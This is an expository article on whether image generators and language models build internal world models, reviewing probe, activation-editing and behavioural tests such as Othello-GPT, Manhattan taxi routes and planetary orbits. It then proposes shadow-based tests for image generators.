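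In one of the two columns for GPT-5.6 Sol, the language model rewrites prompts for an image generator, and in the other it draws the picture itself in code. The two scores are within 3 points of each other on five axes (text, scenes against common sense, physical consistency, calculation, and consistency between distant parts). Much of the difficulty in those tasks seems to be working out what to draw. The largest gap is on the spatial axis, where code scored 28.2 and rewritten prompts 12.5.

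A program that stores the three-dimensional position of every corner and lamp has an explicit model of the scene, and it can use that model to draw the scene with exact perspective and shadows. Its success shows that a computer can meet conditions that image generators fail to meet, and that the judge will accept the result.

This doesn't show that the image networks have no scene model. They might represent surfaces and lights roughly but lack the precision that coordinates provide, as the perspective measurements also suggest. Code also has other advantages here, since the language models could search the web and a plain diagram gives the judge less clutter to deal with. On a separate measure of attractiveness, GPT-6 Astra scored 4.61 out of 10 and GPT-Image-2.5 scored 5.51. The human check of the judge used only pictures from image generators, so the judge's accuracy on code-drawn pictures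 is less certain.

Code does not guarantee a correct scene, because a model can choose the wrong position for an object, such as a lamp, even when the arithmetic is exact. GPT-6 Astra still failed nearly three-quarters of the spatial tasks and did no better on them than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Most of these tests also measure obedience to the prompt, so *GenOlympiad* can't show how often generators draw a scene that contradicts itself.

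### Will more data reach the rare cases?

Cañada and Garabito give an optimistic view of scale. They appeal to the "bitter lesson", the idea that general methods which benefit from more computation eventually overtake methods designed for a single task. Applied to coherence, the argument would be that scene structure helps a network predict pictures. A misplaced roofline adds little to the training loss, so a small network reduces its loss more if it uses its capacity for skies and faces. A larger network can fit those and still have capacity left for the roofline. As the loss falls, more of the remaining error should come from things like shadows and vanishing points, so the network should learn them too.

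The depth results are the best support for this view. More pre-training made the models better at learning to estimate distance, even though pre-training did not include that task.

A sceptic can accept all this and still doubt that unusual scenes will become reliable. 1,000 kinds of object and 50 relations would give 50 million scenes of the form "A in some relation to B". Adding a third object and a second relation would give 2.5 trillion, over a thousand times the number of images in the largest pre-training run by Duisterhof and colleagues. Common scenes will also appear far more often than rare ones in any collection. If a generator depends on having seen something similar, more data will keep improving common scenes but barely improve a vast number of others.

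One *GenOlympiad* task that fits this worry describes a novelty compass whose red needle points south and states that the sun is in the south, so the needle should point at the sun. Generators tend to draw the familiar compass instead, with the needle pointing away from the sun. In another trial, GPT-Image-2 and a Seedream model failed to draw an earphone cable that passed over a pen on one side and under it on the other.

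Optimists reply that a network which represents objects and relations separately doesn't need an example of every combination. GPT-Image-2's success with eight objects and eight relations is hard to explain by memory of similar photographs. But a language model may have planned that picture, and one correct drawing doesn't establish reliability. The disagreement is about whether scaling enables a network to recombine what it has learned or mostly gives it more training examples to stay close to.

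An experiment could separate these possibilities by training generators of several sizes on the same images and captions, with the same text encoder, after removing every picture in which a lamp stands between two objects. Researchers would then prompt each generator for scenes of the removed kind and for ordinary ones, and measure how far the shadow lines miss the lamp. If the errors in both kinds of scene fell at a similar rate as the networks grew, that would strongly support the optimistic view. If shadows improved in ordinary scenes but stayed wrong around a central lamp, the sceptic would have the better explanation.

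An easier first step would be to use the text-to-image models that Duisterhof and colleagues have already trained. These models differ in known ways, and the team has measured how well they learn to estimate depth. Measuring vanishing points in the images they generate before any depth training would show whether the models that become the best depth estimators also draw perspective most accurately.

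## How does the dispute compare with the one about language models?

Researchers argued about language models first, and many of the tests for image generators come from that argument. A language model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained on text alone cannot learn what the words mean, because text gives it only the form of language. Their opponents hold that learning to predict text well can lead a network to model the things the text is about. Viégas and Wattenberg, who worked on the depth experiments with Stable Diffusion, had earlier helped test this idea on a network that learned a board game.

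### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves. The network received each square as an arbitrary symbol, with no information that B4 and C4 are neighbours or that there is a board.

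After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this. The researchers chose one of the four possible first moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

The researchers then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. The best nonlinear probe was wrong on 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% for a probe on the same layer of a randomised network. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20%.

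To test whether the network used this board, the researchers edited the activations at a middle layer until the probe's reading changed for one square, for example from white to black. They repeated the edit at each later layer so that the old board couldn't return. If the edited board had ten legal moves, they compared those with the network's top ten predictions and counted both wrong and missing moves. The edited network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when its original predictions were scored against the edited board. The edits also worked for boards that no legal game can produce, averaging 0.06 errors compared with 2.59.

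Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found out why the linear probes had failed. The network stores whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black or white. If "mine" and black to move are each coded as +1, and "yours" and white to move as −1, a disc is black when the product of the two numbers is +1. A weighted sum can't compute that product, so a linear probe for colour reached only 75% accuracy. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6%.

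A depth probe could fail for the same reason. If a generator stored each object's distance from the camera as a fraction of the main object's distance, the actual distance would be the product of that fraction and the main object's distance, and a linear probe might miss it.

Nanda and colleagues edited the board by adding a single vector at each layer, which reduced errors from 2.72 to 0.10. They also report that guessing the most common state of each square at each point in the game, without looking at the moves, gives a baseline accuracy of 61.8%. Chen and colleagues' study of Stable Diffusion has no equivalent baseline.

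### A board computed by many small rules

A person following an Othello transcript would update the board after every move. Othello-GPT can't do this, because it has only eight layers and a game can last 60 moves. Researchers who analyzed the network in 2024 concluded that it probably relies on a large collection of local rules instead.

One neuron, for example, responds when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It then pushes the network's board towards "theirs" at B4, C4 and D4. The rule is sometimes wrong about B4 or C4, and later layers have to correct it. It also applies only to that part of the board, although the same pattern can occur elsewhere. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a particular move legal. Single neurons in just three of the network's layers detect about three-quarters of these patterns almost perfectly. Singh, Wen and colleagues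 have since used decision trees to search for such neurons automatically (*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, 2025).

The network also has shortcuts that may not need the whole board. From about the middle of the game, it sometimes identifies the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes correct. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules are enough late in the game, when few squares are empty. But the network still uses the board then, because editing it changes the predictions almost perfectly, with 0.11 errors.

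These findings weaken the idea that the network discovered the rules of Othello in the compact form people write them in, but they don't show that it lacks an internal representation of the board. Even if the network computes that representation with hundreds of crude rules, it still meets the definition of a world model used for image generators if later layers use it. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, strengthen the case that such a representation exists by training seven language models on the game. They report that all seven learned the board's layout, with accuracies of up to 99%, and that they learned very similar features.

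### A map of the world, or a record of which words go together

Othello-GPT is a toy model, but in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for a literal map in Llama 2, a family of ordinary language models. They ran the names of 39,585 places through the models, recorded the activations at the end of each name, and trained a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude.

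The probe's score is R², the share of the variation in the true coordinates that its predictions account for. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average location. On places left out of its training, the probe scored 0.91 for the largest model. Probes for the year historical figures died scored 0.84, but probes for places within New York City scored only 0.36.

Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that the network might store only which country a place is in. The probe could then learn to put every French town in the middle of France, and the map would be in the probe rather than in the network. To test this, they trained probes with a whole country left out and then tested them on that country. For each place, they measured error as the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to its true location than its own prediction is. Leaving out the country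 raised the largest model's error from 0.07 to 0.16, while guessing would give 0.5. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the network itself represents space, since it might also store which larger region a place is in.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, asked how much of this map is already present in simple word counts. He used static word vectors, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that tend to appear near it. He averaged the vectors for the words in each name, then used the same kind of probe and the same training and test split as Gurnee and Tegmark. The probes reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for years of death.

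Llama 2 is clearly better than averaged word vectors, but most of the language models' advantage came from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Within a country or a century, all the methods ordered them poorly. Averaged word vectors were also at a disadvantage with names such as "Washington", which can refer to many places. When Barenholtz used vectors for individual Wikipedia entries, most of the remaining gap closed.

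This is a serious objection to treating the probe results as evidence of a world model, but, as Barenholtz acknowledges, it doesn't cover Gurnee and Tegmark's interventions. In one, they fixed a single neuron associated with time at different values and gave the network a prompt about when someone wrote a famous work. Changing the neuron's value changed the decade the network predicted. This shows that the neuron affects answers about dates, but it is little evidence of whether the network uses a map of places.

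A language model that records word statistics may also have a map. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) presents a theory in which simple correlations between words are enough to arrange places on a curved sheet and historical dates along a curve. Its proofs concern word vectors, but the predicted shapes also appear in large language models. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) describes a method for finding such shapes and applies it to Llama 2, using Gurnee and Tegmark's data. Word statistics could therefore supply a rough map that the rest of the network uses, much as a picture's shallow cues could supply a depth map.

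Depth research could adapt Barenholtz's control. A researcher would describe each patch of a picture only by its own colours, texture and position in the frame, then train the usual depth probe on those descriptions. The comparisons with DINOv2 and DeiT III don't provide this control, because those networks process the whole picture.

### Two routes to the same corner

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues test only a network's outputs, without probing its internals. Their tests apply to any world with a finite number of states and fixed rules about which moves are possible in each. In their main example, a state is a taxi's current intersection together with its destination, and a move is a turn.

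"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" uses a version of Connect Four to show why checking the next move isn't enough. The board has seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, and play continues until every column is full. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random will make a legal move more than 99% of the time, because the columns stay open until near the end of the game. A patch mosaic, which is an image assembled from pieces of training images, can also do well on a test that checks only small areas of a picture.

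The sequence-compression test uses two different routes that reach the same corner on the way to the same destination. After each route, the researcher checks which sequences of further turns the network accepts, meaning that it gives every turn a probability above a small threshold, such as 1%. The same streets lie ahead, so the network should accept the same sequences after both routes. If it accepts "east, then north" after one route but not the other, it fails the test for that pair.

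The sequence-distinction test uses pairs of routes that lead to different states, so some sequences of turns are possible from one state but not the other. Recall is the share of these real differences that the network reproduces, and precision is the share of differences in the network's output that are real. The two tests catch opposite faults, so a network that treated every corner alike would pass the compression test but fail the distinction test.

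Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi rides between real pickup and drop-off points in Manhattan. One training set used the shortest routes, another used slightly varied ones, and a third used random walks. All three networks chose a legal next turn nearly every time. The last two columns show how often a whole route was valid when the researchers replaced some of the network's turns with other legal ones that kept the destination reachable.

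| Training routes | Probe finds current intersection | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid, no detours | Valid, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Varied shortest | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first network found the true shortest path 97% of the time, and a probe could usually read the taxi's location from its activations. Yet replacing 1% of its turns reduced the share of its routes that were valid to 69%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 8%. This is a reason for caution about image generators, because most of the evidence available for many of them is a probe and a set of good-looking outputs.

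The researchers also drew the street map that each network's routes implied. Even for the network trained on random walks, the map contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. To check whether occasional random errors could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real Manhattan. The network's mistakes therefore seem to come from something less orderly than an accurate map with occasional random errors.

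Ordinary language models showed a similar gap on seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer but scored only 0.21 on compression, meaning that it often judged further statements differently after two sets of clues that left the same seating arrangements possible.

These weaknesses depend on the training. The random-walk network did much better than the others, and an Othello network trained on random games passed the tests that one trained on championship games failed. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that changing the training task also helps. When a transformer was trained to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn, its compression score on Manhattan taxi rides reached 0.71 and its implied map looked more like the real one.

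### A network that predicts orbits without Newton's law

A network that has a world model should be able to use it for new tasks. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, turn this idea into a test called an inductive-bias probe. An inductive bias is the way a learner tends to generalise from a few examples. Although the test is called a probe, it doesn't read activations. For a world with a finite number of states, it works as follows.

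1. Give every state a random label, 0 or 1. In Othello, all lists of moves that produce the same board get the same label.
2. Train the network a little further on 100 labelled examples.
3. Have it label examples it hasn't seen.
4. Start again from the original network with new random labels, and repeat this many times.
5. Count how often two inputs in the same state get the same label, and how often two inputs in different states get different labels.

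A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer not trained on the game scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict Othello moves therefore did not help the network treat identical boards alike, and it made the network worse at telling different boards apart.

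The researchers found a likely reason. The network tended to give different boards the same label if the same moves were legal on both. When they trained another of their Othello networks to draw the board, it often got discs wrong but still drew a board with the right set of legal moves. It had recovered as much of the board as its original task required. An image generator might likewise represent only as much depth as it needs to draw a convincing picture.

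This result doesn't invalidate the evidence from editing Othello-GPT, because the inductive-bias probe tests what a network carries over to a new task, while an edit tests what it uses for the task it was trained on. The Othello version of the probe was also narrow, since every example came from different orderings of the same ten opening moves.

The best-known experiment in the paper concerns planets. The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law of gravitation gives as

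F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

For our solar system, the researchers gave the network 1% of the true forces, and it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test, they used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. The program found five different formulas when applied to the network's predictions for five different samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered Newton's law every time.

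Two of the researchers' tests address the objection that the network had no chance to learn the masses. A planet's own mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, and the simulation left out the pull between planets. In the test on our solar system, the researchers scaled the forces for each planet so that its mass didn't matter, and the predictions were still poor. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it too failed to recover the law.

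Vafa and colleagues compare the network with Johannes Kepler, who could predict orbits from geometric patterns before Newton explained them. An image generator could similarly learn what rooms look like from almost any angle without representing the light and surfaces that make them look that way.

### What the two disputes share

The evidence has developed in much the same order on both sides, as the table shows.

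| Evidence | Networks trained on moves or text | Image generators |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, compared with a randomised network | 1.7% of squares wrong, against 26.2% | Depth error of 0.47, against 0.95 |
| Edit, compared with no edit | 0.12 errors, against 2.68 | Overlap with target of 0.69, against 0.46 |
| Same information elsewhere | Word vectors contain rough geography | Classifiers contain depth |
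| Local rules | Neurons for particular lines of discs | Patch mosaics in small networks |
| Failures | Routes collapse after detours | Shadows disagree, roles reverse |

The edits are much more convincing for Othello. The Othello edits removed about 96% of the errors, while the edits to Stable Diffusion closed about 43% of the gap between no edit and a perfect overlap. These measures aren't equivalent, and the network that outlined the objects would have made some mistakes even if every edit had worked. But the Othello edits also succeeded on impossible boards. In the closest image experiment, *DiffusionBrowser* steered a video generator, but the steering failed when the requested changes were drastic.

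The two camps also interpret new results much as their counterparts in the language model dispute do. Defenders emphasise that the network builds a representation of something its training data doesn't directly include, and that editing this representation changes the output. Sceptics reply that simpler sources contain much of the same information, and that a network with a real model wouldn't fail so easily. Each camp can accept most of the other's measurements, but they disagree about how coherent a representation has to be before it counts as a model, and no single experiment can settle that.

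### Where the comparison fails

A short program can compute the exact state of an Othello board from the list of moves, and it can also work out which moves should be legal after an edit. A generated street has no exact record to check against, so Chen and colleagues had to rely on MiDaS's estimates. Part of the difference between the two sets of edits may be that Othello is easier to score.

The training data also differ in how they relate to the world. A photograph is a projection of a scene, so although the photographer chooses the view, the positions of a lamp and a chair determine where the chair's shadow falls. Someone describing the same scene in writing can mention the chair and leave out the shadow. This difference makes Bender and Koller's argument harder to apply to pictures. The word "far" is linked to distance by convention, whereas an object takes up less of a photograph the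 farther away it is, regardless of any convention. A sceptic could still point out that a flat picture doesn't determine distances, since a small chair nearby can look the same as a large one farther away.

Othello differs from both because the list of moves determines the board completely. This makes it an unusually favourable case for finding a hidden state, so success there doesn't show that a network could recover an equally exact scene from photographs.

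The taxi network learned more from random walks than from efficient routes, and the Othello networks learned more from random games than from expert ones. Photographs may also resemble the efficient routes and expert games, because people take them for a purpose, usually from eye level, in good light and with the subject near the middle. Computer-rendered rooms with lamps and cameras in random places would be closer to the random walks. Training two small generators, one on each kind of picture, would show whether variety also helps them learn the structure of scenes.

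Still pictures involve no actions, so anyone applying the tests by Vafa and colleagues to them needs a substitute for the next move.

### A taxi test for pictures

Vafa and colleagues leave more complicated worlds to future work, but they suspect the ideas behind their two tests would apply to them too. In a picture, the part already visible can stand in for the route so far, and a part the generator fills in can stand in for the turns that follow.

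Suppose a program renders rooms with furniture on the left, a thin post on the right, and a lamp just outside the frame. The furniture has correct shadows, but a researcher blanks out the floor around the post and has an image generator fill it in. The hidden state is the positions of the lamp and the camera.

For the compression test, the researcher makes two rooms with the same lamp, camera and post but different furniture, colours and flooring. The post should cast the same shadow in both. For the distinction test, the furniture stays the same and the lamp moves. If the top of the post is at (40, 20) in the picture and the lamp would appear at (0, 50), the line from the top of the post to the tip of its shadow should slope down at about 37 degrees. If the lamp moves to (−60, 50), the slope should fall to about 17 degrees.

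The researcher would average the slope over perhaps 20 starting noises per room. The compression score could be the share of same-lamp pairs whose averages agree within 5 degrees. The distinction score could be the share of different-lamp pairs whose averages differ by the right amount, to within 5 degrees. A generator that always drew the same shadow would do well on compression but fail on distinction.

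Morita and colleagues' missing-shadow experiment covers part of this test, but they didn't change the lighting while keeping the objects fixed. Putting the lamp between the furniture and the post would also keep a generator from passing by copying the direction of nearby shadows.

The test also needs a version of the random-error control used for the Manhattan map. The researcher would measure how far the generator's shadows are from the correct ones, then add random errors of the same size to correct shadows. If the altered shadows still pointed to roughly one lamp in each room while the generator's did not, imprecise drawing alone would not explain the generator's errors. If both sets scattered equally, the generator might still have a good internal model but draw imprecisely.

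For an image generator, a detour would be a change partway through generation. After a few denoising steps, a researcher could replace the area around the lamp with a noisy version of the same room lit from another side, then let the generator finish. A generator that keeps track of the lighting should redraw the shadows elsewhere to match, provided the change comes early enough that the layout is still flexible. The researcher would make the same change at several steps to account for this timing.

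The inductive-bias probe needs even less adaptation. A researcher would give each lamp position a random label, train the generator's network a little further on 100 labelled rooms, and check whether it gives the same label to new rooms with the lamp in the same position, whatever furniture they contain. The baseline would be a network of the same design without pre-training. If pre-training gave no advantage, as happened with the Othello transformer, whatever the generator had learned about lighting would not have carried over to a task other than drawing.
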